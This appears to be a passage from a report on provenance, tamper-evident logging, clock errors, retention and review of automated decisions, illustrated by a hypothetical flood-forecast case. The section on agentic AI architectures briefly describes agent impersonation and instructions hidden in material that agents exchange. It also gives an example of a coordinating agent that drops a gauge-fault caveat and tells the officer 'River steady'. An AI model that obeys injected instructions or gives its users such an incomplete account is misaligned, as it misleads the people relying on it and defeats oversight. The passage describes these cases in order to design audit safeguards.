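The operator gets a notification that something has changed and that an explanation is available, but doesn't see the graph itself. In the first version, the explanation was a table of events in order, which an animated speaker described while the system highlighted the relevant places on a map. To compose the explanation, the software starts from the item in question, such as the vehicle's task, and follows the PROV relations back. It arranges what it finds as a tree, with the main point at the root and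 background and elaboration on the branches. It can then cut branches for an operator who is busy or already knows the background.

Wark and colleagues demonstrate that software can produce such an explanation from PROV records without a programmer listing the dependencies in advance. They report no trial with operators, so the demonstration does not establish whether an operator with twelve vehicles would notice a bad report sooner or ignore the animated speaker.

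A second paper in the collection, by Mor Vered and colleagues, did compare two ways of giving people explanations. Operators either had to go through information about an automated agent's reasoning in a fixed order or chose which parts to see. Choosing reduced their workload and increased their trust in the agent without affecting their performance. More trust isn't always an improvement, though, and people can choose only what they think of asking about. According to the paper, an advantage of the fixed order is that operators are sure to see particular information. The flood service could combine the two by automatically showing an open gauge alarm on the commander's screen and leaving the rest of the graph for anyone who asks.

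AIM's recorder is also limited to what passes through the hub, which matters for both Minab and the flood. If the maintenance company's alarms don't go through the flood service's hub, the commander will get a clear, well-organised explanation that leaves them out.

### Turning the graph into sentences

Huynh and colleagues' method, which produced the letters about credit cards and school places, also starts from PROV. A data engineer designs a provenance template, a small graph with blanks in it. For the flood service, a template might have blanks for the forecast, each gauge and the person who accepted the forecast. When somebody makes a decision, data from the application's logs fills the blanks to produce a graph of that decision.

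The engineer also writes queries that extract facts from the graph, and an explanation plan that determines how to arrange them. Ordinary language-generation software then takes care of the grammar. A plan for the flood investigators might produce:

> The 02:10 forecast used the bridge gauge, which raised a fault alarm at 02:17, three minutes before the incident commander confirmed.

Every fact in this sentence comes from a record that the investigator can open, but the sentence could still be seriously unfair to the commander, because a reader will probably assume that the commander knew about the alarm. Huynh and colleagues require that explanations not mislead their recipients. To meet that requirement, the plan needs a second query that checks the saved screens and, if the alarm is missing from the commander's, adds "The alarm did not appear on the commander's screen."

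AIM composes its explanation from whatever relations it finds, while this method uses sentences people planned beforehand. Planned sentences are easier to check against a legal duty, and readers get the same wording for the same facts. But if the engineer didn't think to write a sentence about maintenance alarms, the explanation will omit the alarm even if the graph contains it. Planned sentences are a sensible choice for a letter to a disappointed parent, but an investigator also needs access to the graph.

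The credit card case also involves two organisations. A bank refuses an applicant after receiving a report from a credit reference agency, so a full explanation may need to identify the agency's report and the records behind it. The case study measured how much work the engineers had to do but did not evaluate the finished explanations, which the method covers in a later phase.

### Giving the same thing the same name

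Somebody has to write the alternateOf line, which joins two names, and keep it correct. A wrong link may be worse than none, because an alarm about an upstream gauge would then cast doubt on a good forecast, while the faulty gauge would still look fine.

Replacing equipment causes this kind of problem. If a technician fits a new gauge at the bridge, the location is still BRIDGE-2 but the stock number changes. An old alarm for M-0417 should no longer count against new readings from the bridge, but it should still count against readings from that January night. The service therefore needs separate identifiers for the place and the device, and a record of the dates each device was at each place.

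Linking records is harder when a site has been divided, as happened at Minab. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and new walls then separated it from the base. If a database has one identifier for the whole compound, nobody can correct the school's classification without changing the base's. Somebody first has to split the entry and decide which of the old reports belong to each part. Only the inquiry could establish whether a shared identifier contributed to the error, but any organisation that tracks places over many years will face this problem.

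Decisions need identifiers too. If the flood system gives the 02:10 forecast a number, and every later message, approval and phone note includes it, an investigator can collect these records without guessing from times and names which ones belong together. Software may not capture the link between a phone call and a forecast, so the number should also be short enough for a commander to tell the director "this is about forecast 214".

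The service can check the whole arrangement with little effort. Once a month, a technician could set off a test alarm on one gauge, and somebody in the control room could time how long it takes to appear beside the forecasts that use that gauge's readings. If the alarm never appears, the service has found a broken link before an emergency.

### When a contract and its users disagree

Palantir and some Centcom staff seem to have had different ideas about who would notice outdated intelligence. The two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that such differences aren't uncommon among people who use tools like Maven. They can arise because few operators read the contract, and most learn what a system does by watching it.

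The flood service's officers could have formed a mistaken expectation in this way. The previous day's update had raised the delay before a frozen-gauge warning from 60 minutes to 180. An officer who saw no warning at 02:10 and concluded that the gauges were fine would have been relying on the old 60-minute delay. The supplier could still correctly say that the contract makes the service responsible for its own data.

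The forecast's record should therefore list each check on its inputs, the result and the organisation responsible for the check. It should allow at least three results: "no problem found", "problem found" and "not checked". On most screens, "no problem found" and "not checked" look identical because neither shows a warning. If the duty officer had seen "bridge gauge: not checked for changes under 3 hours", they would have found the expectation harder to keep.

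Maven's new functions make such a list more important. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets have outdated classifications and the software flags 12 of them. That would be an improvement, but reviewers might examine the other eight less carefully than before because the software had apparently cleared them. To get real figures, a command would have to record which version of the check ran on each target and what it found, then have people re-examine a sample of the targets it passed.

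A buyer can also require the handoff in the contract. The supplier might agree to report any fault to the buyer within five minutes of learning about it, using the buyer's identifier for the equipment. Without such a clause, the company that maintains the gauges has no contractual duty to pass on an alarm it receives.

### AI agents that delegate to other agents

Some proposed systems would create handoffs within the software. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) outlines one for the Brazilian armed forces. It uses AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can plan, query databases and use other tools over many steps. A coordinating agent would divide an officer's request into smaller tasks and delegate each to a specialised agent with access only to certain data and tools. The agents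 could suggest and rank options, but a person would have to approve any recommendation before it affected operational or weapon systems.

The proposal requires each recommendation to come with a justification that the officer can trace to the data behind it. It also requires each command that an agent processes to be attributable to an authenticated source in the chain of command, with full logging for later audit. PROV can represent this attribution by using actedOnBehalfOf to link the specialised agent to the coordinating agent and the coordinating agent to the officer, so that an investigator could trace any action back to a person.

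Records that let reviewers verify the source of each instruction would be valuable, because agents can receive instructions from unauthorised sources. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which attackers impersonated one agent to another or hid instructions in material that agents exchanged. Some of these attacks succeeded every time against systems without adequate safeguards. A log that recorded only "request from coordinating agent" would contain the same words for a real request and a forged one.

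A reviewer who knows who gave an order still can't tell whether its meaning changed as it was passed on. Suppose the duty officer asks whether the river is rising. The coordinating agent passes the question to a gauge agent, which replies "bridge gauge unchanged since 23:50, possible fault". The coordinating agent then tells the officer "River steady". Every command in this exchange came from an authorised source, but the coordinating agent left out the possible fault and nobody was there to notice. To find the omission, a reviewer needs the full text of the messages between the agents as well as the final answer.

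The proposal is only a design, and Braga and colleagues say that it needs a prototype and a simulated exercise. They suggest using the exercise to measure, among other things, the fraction of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence. That fraction could fall quickly as agents delegate further. If each of five handoffs preserved the link to its source 95% of the time, the chance of a complete chain would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

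A high score on this measure would not rule out an error like the one in Minab, because a recommendation that led back without a gap to a database entry that listed the school as a naval facility would count as fully traceable. The exercise should therefore also include some out-of-date sources, with corrections stored elsewhere, and measure how often the corrections reach the officer. Access limits are a further problem, because the proposal gives agents different data at different levels of command. An agent working for a senior officer may not be able to open the sensor records that would explain a recommendation from below.

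### Caveats on the way up

People also lose caveats, often without saying anything false. Suppose news of the flood forecast passes through a regional desk on its way to the director.

| Time | From → to | Words | What the sender left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Duty officer → commander | "30%, under the 40% line. Haven't opened the gauge readings. Tom would wake the riverside." | The update the day before |
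| 02:20 | Commander → regional desk | "Forecast is 30%, under the threshold. Not evacuating." | The unopened readings and Tom's view |
| 02:45 | Regional desk → director | "Low risk." | The figure and the threshold |

Each person had a fair reason for shortening the message. The commander had already considered Tom's view, and the desk was probably summarising thirty districts. But by 02:45 the director can't tell that anyone had a doubt, and nobody has mentioned the 02:17 fault alarm. The US bills of 2026 would require systems to keep records of the data behind a target, but the person at the top of the chain can't use those records if they stay at the bottom.

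Making each caveat a separate record, linked to the forecast it concerns and marked open or closed, would work better than asking staff to write longer summaries, which would help only for a while. Software can then follow the links forward and attach any open caveat to every message based on that forecast, even if the writer leaves it out. The desk could still write "low risk", but the director's screen would show "30%, threshold 40%, 1 open doubt: bridge gauge" underneath. Anyone with the authority to close a caveat could do so by giving a name and a reason, such as "technician on site, river level confirmed by eye".

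This would fail if officers attached a caveat to everything. The doctors in the Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of their drug alerts, and a director with forty open doubts to review would soon dismiss them too. The service could instead send up only the caveats that might change the decision. If an officer doubts a gauge reading, the service could rerun the forecast with a range of plausible river levels. The caveat can stay with the duty officer if none of these brings the result to 40%, but the director should hear about it if one gives 60%.

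Some doubts don't fit this test. Nobody can put Tom's view into the forecasting model, and "the duty officer is new" might matter more than any sensor reading. A commander should be able to mark such doubts for the director by hand, but only one or two a night, so that a mark still shows that a doubt is important.

Corrections have to follow the same links. If the maintenance company confirms the fault at 02:50, the software can look up everyone who received a message based on the 02:10 forecast and notify them that the forecast is no longer reliable. It can't do this for people who were told by phone unless somebody noted who was on the call. The latest time to start evacuating is 03:30, so a correction at 02:50 would give the director forty minutes to act.

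## Protecting, storing and sharing the records

After the district has flooded, the linked records become evidence, and some of the people who can edit them may want to change them. At 02:14 the duty officer wrote "Haven't opened gauge readings". At 06:30 someone with a password could change that to "Gauge readings normal", and an ordinary database would still show the entry as written at 02:14.

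### A hash chain over three entries

Hashes, the short fingerprints that identify a model's weights in the manifest, can also protect these records. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a code usually written as 64 characters. If a hash function is sound, nobody can in practice find two different files with the same code.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a hash chain in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. The three entries below are from the flood night, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes.

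| Entry | Contents | Hash of the entry before | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10, forecast 30%, no evacuation advised | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14, duty officer accepts: "Haven't opened gauge readings" | 7c1e | b84d |
| 3 | 02:20, incident commander confirms | b84d | 20fa |

Suppose somebody changes the officer's words in entry 2. An investigator who recomputes the hash from the new words gets 91c3, which doesn't match the b84d in the log. The editor can replace b84d with 91c3, but entry 3 still contains b84d as the hash of the entry before it. If the editor updates entry 3 to match, its hash changes from 20fa to 5e07. The editor then has to do the same for every later entry.

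Someone who controls the whole log can do all this in seconds, and the rewritten chain will pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that such a rewrite can be detected only with an external anchor, a copy of the latest hash kept where the editor can't reach it. If entry 3 was the last one before 03:00 and the flood service sent its hash, 20fa, to a neighbouring fire service on the hour, an investigator comparing that copy with the log would find 5e07 in the log instead.

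An independent party has to hold the anchor, because the flood service would be a party to any dispute about the flood. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) criticises Amazon's CloudTrail, which protects the integrity of cloud logs, because its users have to trust Amazon, and that trust is misplaced if Amazon is a party to a dispute.

An anchor also helps when somebody deletes the last entries in a log. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, reports that its chain accepts an empty log or one whose last entries are missing. If somebody deleted entry 3, the commander's confirmation would be gone, but the first two entries would still match. Hourly anchors leave up to an hour of recent entries exposed. That would hardly matter here, since few people had a motive to alter the 02:14 entry before 05:30, and by then the service would have sent out three more anchors.

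Hash-chaining the records takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a hash-chained log for AI-assisted decisions that takes tens of microseconds per event. At 50 microseconds per event, logging 2,000 decisions a day with 20 events each would take two seconds a day. The software detected every change that Nakrani introduced in 2,000 random trials. Nakrani notes that this result follows from how a hash chain works, so the trials mainly tested the code.

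### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain requires reading all of it. This is slow for a long log, and a resident's lawyer who wants to verify one entry needs access to everyone else's. Crosby and Wallach estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that proving one event belongs to a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. Their prototype, which uses a form of Merkle tree, did it with 3 KB.

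*Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains the idea with 16 records. The software hashes each record, then joins the 16 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves eight. It repeats this to get four, two and finally one. The service publishes that top hash.

To prove that a record is in the tree, the service gives the lawyer the record and four hashes: those of the neighbouring record, the neighbouring pair, the neighbouring group of four and the other half of the tree. The lawyer hashes the record, combines the result with the neighbouring record's hash to get the hash of the pair, and repeats this with each of the remaining hashes in turn. If the final result matches the published top hash, the record was in the tree. The lawyer sees only hashes of the other 15 records.

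The proof needs one hash for each level, and each level has half as many hashes as the one below. For a log of *N* records, the proof therefore needs about log₂ *N* hashes, and doubling the log adds one more. At 2,000 decisions a day, a year's log has 730,000 records. Twenty levels are enough for these, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

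The tree also allows a short proof that last month's log is the beginning of this month's. An auditor who kept the old top hash can use this proof to confirm that nobody has removed or changed last month's entries. But a dishonest service could show one log to the inquiry and a different one to the residents, and each would look consistent. The inquiry and the residents would have to compare top hashes to discover the difference.

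The technique works on a very large scale. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of the certificates that identify secure websites, according to *Right to History* (2026). Hash functions become less secure over time, though. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 and that researchers broke it in 2017. A service that keeps records for decades should add hashes from a newer function while the old one is still secure.

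### True entries and missing entries

The river reading of "1.82 m, 02:05" would have a valid hash in the chain even though the river had risen. If the officer had typed "Gauge readings normal" at 02:14 without looking at them, the chain would protect that entry too. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user could insert "garbage". Their tree only ensures that nobody can later hide or change an entry without risking discovery.

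A hash chain also can't show that nothing was left out. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents act within signed permissions, claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting its operator. That can only apply to actions that passed through the system. If the commander gave an order by phone and nobody logged it, the numbering has no gap and the hashes still match. To find missing entries, an auditor has to compare the log with records that somebody else keeps. The phone company's records might show a four-minute call at 02:16 that appears nowhere in the flood service's log.

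Somebody also has to run the checks. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody audits isn't tamper-evident, since its keeper can safely alter any entry nobody will examine. A weekly check by someone outside the control room would be enough for the flood service.

### When two clocks disagree

The maintenance company's computer runs six minutes slow. It raised the alarm about the bridge gauge at 02:17 but stamped it 02:11.

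| Event | Recorded time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge alarm | 02:11 | 02:17 |
| Duty officer accepts | 02:14 | 02:14 |
| Incident commander confirms | 02:20 | 02:20 |

An investigator who sorts these by recorded time will put the alarm three minutes before the acceptance, when it actually came three minutes after, and may conclude that the officer ignored it. The commander will also seem to have had nine minutes' notice instead of three. Both organisations' hash chains would still pass every check, because nobody has altered either log.

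A six-minute error isn't unusual. *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid*, an article in the engineering magazine ENR, reports that investigators of the 2003 North American blackout found simultaneous events recorded as much as seven minutes apart. RAPS, a society for people who work in healthcare regulation, describes a study of 1,700 devices at four US hospitals in which 3% showed the correct time, 20% were wrong by half an hour or more, and one ultrasound machine was 42 years behind.

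Clocks drift even after somebody sets them correctly. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* (Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues, 2022) cites a video camera and a hospital server whose clocks drifted apart by about half a second an hour. At that rate, the two clocks would be about six minutes apart after 30 days.

The usual remedy is to choose one master clock and have every other clock check against it through the Network Time Protocol. Suppose the maintenance computer sends a request when its own clock shows 02:11:00.0. The master clock receives the request at 02:17:00.1 and replies at once, and the reply arrives when the computer's clock shows 02:11:00.2. The computer averages the gaps between the two clocks on the way out and on the way back:

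(360.1 s + 359.9 s) ÷ 2 = 360 s

The travel time makes one gap longer and the other shorter, so it cancels out if it is the same both ways. The computer can then calculate that it is six minutes slow. According to a medical imaging standard, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.17 2022a* (2022), the clocks on ordinary equipment should agree within about half a second, which would be more than accurate enough for the flood records.

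Correcting a clock can also make a log confusing. If the maintenance company's clock is six minutes slow and is fixed at 08:00, the times in the log jump from 07:54 to 08:00. If the clock had been fast, the times would go backwards, and two different events could have the same stamp. Each entry should therefore have a number as well as a time. The log should also include the size of each correction, so that an investigator can adjust the earlier stamps, adding six minutes in the case of the slow clock.

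Automatic checks find only some of these errors. Goodwin and colleagues describe an Australian drug and alcohol service where 834 of 9,379 admissions had a start time later than their end time. A similar check would catch a record that shows an officer accepting a forecast before the system issued it. It wouldn't catch the alarm stamped 02:11, because an alarm can come before an acceptance.

Handwritten times need a wider margin of error. In a survey that Goodwin and colleagues cite, half of clinicians relied on wall clocks in emergencies and 46% on their own watches or phones. People also tend to round to the nearest five minutes, so "02:15" in a notebook could mean any time from about 02:12 to 02:17, even if the watch was accurate. The record should show where each time came from. It should also store times in a form that daylight saving doesn't affect, because 01:30 occurs twice on the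 night the clocks go back.

Two organisations can sometimes prove the order of events without trusting either clock. Suppose the flood service sends the hash of entry 2, the officer's acceptance, to the maintenance company at 02:15, and the company's software includes it in its next entry, the alarm. The alarm must then have come after the acceptance, whatever its time stamp, because nobody could have known the hash before entry 2 existed.

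### Units that lose their connection

Suppose a fire crew by the river loses its signal at 02:12. Its tablet should keep its own numbered, hash-chained log, with a note of the last forecast it received. When the signal returns at 04:00, the tablet uploads the log, and the flood service records when the log arrived and how far the tablet's clock had drifted. An investigator can then tell that the crew was working from the 02:10 forecast and could not have seen a correction sent at 02:50.

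Until the upload, the tablet holds the only copy of the log. If the radio is too weak for photographs but can carry a short message, the tablet can send its latest hash, which at 32 bytes is smaller than most text messages. Nobody could then alter or shorten the earlier part of the log without detection. But the log can't be recovered from a hash if the tablet falls in the river, so the crew's vehicle should carry a second copy.

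A thief or an enemy might also capture a device and forge its history. To prevent this, the device can seal each entry with a secret key, hash the key to make the next one, and erase the old one. Headquarters keeps a copy of the starting key to check the seals. Someone who takes a tablet at 03:00 gets only the current key and can't forge an entry from 02:30. They can forge later entries, so headquarters needs to record when it lost control of the device.

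### How much to keep

A text record of one decision, with its inputs, output, reasons and links, might take 50 KB. If the decision relied on satellite or drone pictures, the file might take 20 MB. For a large service with 2,000 decisions a day, the totals are:

2,000 × 50 KB × 365 = 36.5 GB a year

2,000 × 20 MB × 365 = 14.6 TB a year

The text would fit on a cheap memory stick, so lack of space is never a good reason to delete it. Pictures take 400 times as much space and would fill 14.6 TB a year, or 43.8 TB with two backups. The service can save space by storing each picture once and putting only its hash in the record of each decision that used it. If each picture served 20 decisions, the 14.6 TB would shrink to 730 GB.

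Where pictures aren't shared like this, a service can use tiered retention, keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The scheme below is one example.

| What the service keeps | For how long | Storage when full |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures for every decision | 90 days | 3.6 TB |
| Pictures for one decision in 20 | 10 years | 7.3 TB |
| Text for every decision | 10 years | 365 GB |

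This comes to about 11 TB, compared with 146 TB for keeping every picture for ten years. But somebody has to choose the one in 20 before knowing which decisions will matter. As with written reasons, a rule that picks only overrides and forecasts near the threshold would miss some faults.

Keeping the pictures from a random 5% of decisions gives partial protection. If a fault affected 40 decisions, the chance that the pictures from at least one survive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, so the sample is fairly good for discovering a recurring fault. It is very poor for one family's claim, because the pictures from any particular decision have only a 5% chance of surviving.

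The service also needs to stop deleting records after an incident. For the January flood, the 90 days would run out in April, sooner than the six-month legal minimum for logs. The flood should automatically trigger a hold on the records of every decision that used the same model or gauges.

Routine deletion can also look like a cover-up. Crosby and Wallach propose labelling entries in the tree so that the service can delete old ones under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. For instance, an auditor could check that every missing picture was more than 90 days old and not under a hold. Somebody could still misuse the labels, so the service should record who applies or changes them.

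### Secrecy, privacy and theft

Access is hardest to arrange for classified records. A targeting file may combine a satellite picture that many officers can see with an agent's report that very few can, and the whole file then tends to become as secret as the report. Under the need-to-know rule, even a commander with the right clearance may be refused access to the report, but might still need to know that it is seven years old. The file should therefore record the report's age and the source's reliability in separate fields from the source's identity, with a lower classification wherever possible.

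Outside review is harder, since the organisation under review often decides what is secret. Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult* notes that poor access to information and long delays already hamper investigations of harm in war, and that states have wide discretion over how to investigate. Digital logs could help, but only if somebody outside the chain of command has the clearance to open them. For everyone else, the organisation can release a version with hashes in place of the secret fields. If a court later orders it to disclose a field, the court can use the hash to check whether the contents have been changed.

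The flood file might contain personal data, such as a list of residents who need help to leave and their illnesses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need and often to erase it on request, but removing an entry breaks the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing its hashes from digests of the contents, not from the encrypted contents themselves. The service can then destroy the contents, and the chain can still be verified. It logs the deletion as an entry.

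*Mandato* similarly stores hashes in place of sensitive values. This protects a long document better than a phone number. A UK mobile number has nine digits after the "07", so an ordinary computer can quickly hash all billion possibilities to find the match. The software should add a long random value to the number before hashing, and destroy that value when it erases the number.

Either method mainly preserves the fact that somebody made a decision and what it was. If the officer's reasons mentioned a resident's illness, the service might erase the reasons along with the mention of the illness. It would be better for officers to write "resident 14 can't use stairs" and keep the names in a separate file, so that the service can delete the names without deleting the reasons. *PerceptFence* goes further and records only its software's decisions, never what was on the screen. That suits a privacy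 tool, but with such a record the duty officer couldn't prove what the flood system displayed.

Suppliers also keep some material secret, such as system instructions and test results. Ojewale and colleagues' signed pointers let a reviewer confirm that a document exists without reading it, but that isn't much help if the reviewer needs to know whether the supplier instructed the model to write "low risk". A buyer can require the supplier to deposit the full text with a neutral third party, who releases it to an investigator after a serious incident. The buyer has to put this requirement in the contract, because the supplier has little reason to agree to it after an incident.

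Detailed records are also useful to an adversary. The flood file lists the weak gauges, the threshold and the people on duty at night. A military equivalent could show an enemy what deceives the system and how long commanders take to respond. Encryption helps, as does splitting the record so that one stolen password doesn't open all of it. The system should also log each time someone opens the file, although this only reveals a theft after it has happened. A field unit can encrypt its entries with a key that can't decrypt them, so that anyone who captures the unit learns little about earlier decisions.

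### The order to keep what OpenAI had promised to delete

A lawsuit can force an organisation to keep data that it has promised to erase. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, alleging in part that OpenAI's models can reproduce Times articles word for word. On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The software developer Willison noted that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and the outputs of paying customers' programs, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

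OpenAI had promised users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, which it couldn't do if it obeyed the order. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and said it rested on speculation that the plaintiffs might find something useful. The plaintiffs also had an interest in preserving the chats, because a chat that reproduced an article would be evidence, and nobody could recover it once it was erased. Judge Wang refused within days to reconsider or narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

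OpenAI complied by moving the data to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. Its deletion policy had always made an exception for legal duties, but a person who deleted a chat in June 2025 may well not have known about the exception or that it now covered nearly every consumer.

The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers. It also didn't affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their requests and answers. This creates a bad incentive, because the easiest way for an organisation to avoid such an order is to keep no records. That may be reasonable for a private chat, but a flood service that kept no records would have nothing to show an inquiry.

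The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve data, and it ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of accounts linked to web domains the plaintiffs had identified. This much narrower duty depends on being able to search for the relevant accounts. An organisation that labels its records well has a better chance of persuading a court to accept a narrow hold from the start.

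The order also affected organisations not involved in the lawsuit. If the flood service had rented its language model from OpenAI that summer on standard terms, OpenAI would have had to keep the summaries it generated, including any residents' names in them. The service would do better to use a zero-retention agreement, leave names out of its requests and store its own copy of every summary.

Records that survive may also have to be handed to the other side in a lawsuit. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). But six months earlier she had refused OpenAI's request for the logs of an AI tool used at the New York Times, because they were neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York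 Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025)).

### Candid entries as evidence against their authors

The same order in March 2026 required OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal. A duty officer who hears of such a case might hesitate to write "Haven't opened gauge readings". Those words are the most useful part of the entry for the commander, but they would be just as useful to a lawyer suing the service. An officer who expects them to be used in court may write "Reviewed all available information" instead, which would leave the next commander with no useful information.

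Military aviation has dealt with this problem by running two investigations. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* describes a safety board that can take testimony under a promise of confidentiality. The board's report has a factual part and a privileged part, which contains the testimony and the board's deliberations. The factual part goes in full to a separate accident board, whose report is public. The Air Force can use the privileged part only to prevent further accidents, and Kirtland Air Force Base says that it cannot be used for disciplinary action.

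U.S. civil aviation has different rules. According to the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), an instruction on joint investigations, what witnesses tell the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) isn't privileged, and the relevant parts become public. But a court can't admit the NTSB's report as evidence.

| Process | What a witness said | The investigators' conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Military safety board | Can be confidential | Restricted to accident prevention |
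| Military accident board | Doesn't receive the confidential testimony | Public |
| NTSB | Relevant parts public | Public, but not admissible in court |
| Ordinary lawsuit | Open to disclosure if relevant and proportionate | The court reaches its own |

The argument for protection is that people tell investigators more, and sooner, if their answers can't end their careers. The sooner the Air Force learns why an aircraft crashed, the sooner it can ground the others. Maj. Gen. Sean Choquette, the Air Force's chief of safety, says that the safety privilege gives personnel confidence in the process because it "protects open discussion and deliberation". American courts have accepted much of this argument. In 1984 the Supreme Court called the privilege "well-recognized", and courts have agreed that releasing the investigators' analysis could stifle their candour, according to The Mobility Forum's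 *The DoD Safety Privilege*. These are judgements about how people are likely to behave, and they don't measure how much more people say when promised protection.

One argument for disclosure is that if somebody drowned because an officer didn't look at a gauge, the family deserves to know, and a court needs the evidence to decide their claim fairly. Secrecy can also protect a senior official who approved a bad threshold more than it protects the officer, whose name is on the acceptance anyway. Even people in aviation who want courts to keep out of safety investigations don't ask for complete immunity. One speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that justice can benefit safety where an investigation uncovers wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

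The words the officer typed at 02:14 belong in the factual record because they are part of the decision. Without them, a reviewer has only a log that says "accepted". They may also be the officer's best defence, because they show an honest person with four minutes to decide. The safety interview the next day is different because the officer might not give it without a promise of confidentiality. Protecting it therefore deprives a court of less evidence than protecting the typed words would. If the officer says that everyone on the night shift skips the gauge readings, the service can fix that quickly without using the statement to discipline anyone.

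Even with this division, the officer still has a reason to be guarded at 02:14. The service can promise not to discipline anyone for admitting in an entry that they hadn't checked something, while still punishing false entries. But it can't promise that a court will never read the entry. It can't promise that for the interview either, unless the law gives it a privilege like the Air Force's. A manager who says "this stays between us" when the law doesn't support it may get one candid interview, but people will probably stop being candid once a court orders disclosure.

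## Reviewing a decision from its records

An outside reviewer who opens the flood file in September can find out what the forecast would have been with a working gauge, which nobody in the control room could have known. The reviewer has the frozen reading, the river level that the gauge's owner later worked out, and archived copies of both forecasting models.

### Four replays

The previous day's update replaced model 3.1 with model 3.2, and the bridge gauge froze at 23:50. Either could have lowered the forecast, so the reviewer runs each model with and without the gauge fault, using the software build that model had at the time.

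| | Frozen gauge | Correct gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (3.1) | 32% | 57% |
| New model (3.2) | 30% | 55% |

The service had the new model and the frozen gauge that night. Rerunning the model with that gauge gives 30% again, so the saved forecast is probably genuine and the archive works.

Correcting the gauge reading raises the forecast by 25 points with either model, while switching from the old model to the new one lowers it by 2 points with either reading. Only the gauge correction moves the forecast across the 40% threshold. If the service had kept the old model, the forecast would have been 32%, and the system would still have advised leaving people at home.

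The reviewer needs all four runs. With only the original forecast (30%) and the old model's result for the correct gauge (57%), the reviewer could not tell how much of the 27-point difference came from each cause. If the old model had given 42% with the frozen gauge, either keeping the old model or fixing the gauge alone would have produced advice to evacuate, and the report would have to name both causes.

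The "correct" river level is an estimate. Suppose it is 2.32 m, compared with the frozen value of 1.82 m. If the forecast rises evenly between the two, it reaches 40% at 2.02 m, so the conclusion holds unless the estimate is more than 30 cm too high. The forecast may not rise evenly, so the reviewer should also replay it at a few levels in between.

These results show that the new model wasn't at fault, but the update also lengthened the delay before a frozen-gauge warning. The four replays don't test that change, because the filter only warns staff and doesn't affect the forecast. To test it, the reviewer has to run the saved gauge readings through the filter with each setting. This confirms that the filter would have warned staff at 00:50 with the old setting. It would therefore be wrong to report that the update made no difference, because the longer delay was its most important change.

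### Who could have known about the alarm

After the reviewer corrects for the maintenance company's slow clock, the fault alarm falls at 02:17, between the duty officer's acceptance and the commander's confirmation.

| Person | Time of action | The alarm by then | What had reached the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | 02:14 | Still three minutes away | 30%, "River steady", and gauge readings in a panel the officer didn't open |
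| Incident commander | 02:20 | Three minutes old, at the maintenance desk | 30%, the officer's note about the unopened readings, and Tom's view |
| Regional director | 02:45 | 28 minutes old, at the maintenance desk | "Low risk" |

The alarm didn't exist yet, so the duty officer can't have ignored it. The officer could have opened the gauge readings, which would have shown the same number since 23:50, but didn't, and honestly recorded that in the entry. Whether this was careless depends on facts outside the entry, such as whether the procedure required checking the readings, how many other districts needed attention, and whether anyone else on the night shift opens that panel.

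When the commander confirmed, the neighbouring organisation had evidence of the fault that the commander did not have. A saved copy of the commander's screen would establish this. It would be unfair to find that the commander disregarded the alarm, but the alarm's absence doesn't answer every question about the decision. The officer noted that nobody had opened the readings, and somebody could have done so in one of the six minutes the commander had.

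The reviewer can estimate how much a check would have helped. The earlier calculation assumed a 60% chance of a flood if the river was rising, but the replay gave 55%. With the replayed figure, the overall chance of a flood reaches the threshold when the chance of a hidden rise is 40%, rather than one in three. A commander who learned that the gauge had been stuck for two and a half hours in heavy rain might well have put the chance of a hidden rise above 40%. An evacuation ordered at 02:20 would have ended at about 04:20, over an hour before the water came.

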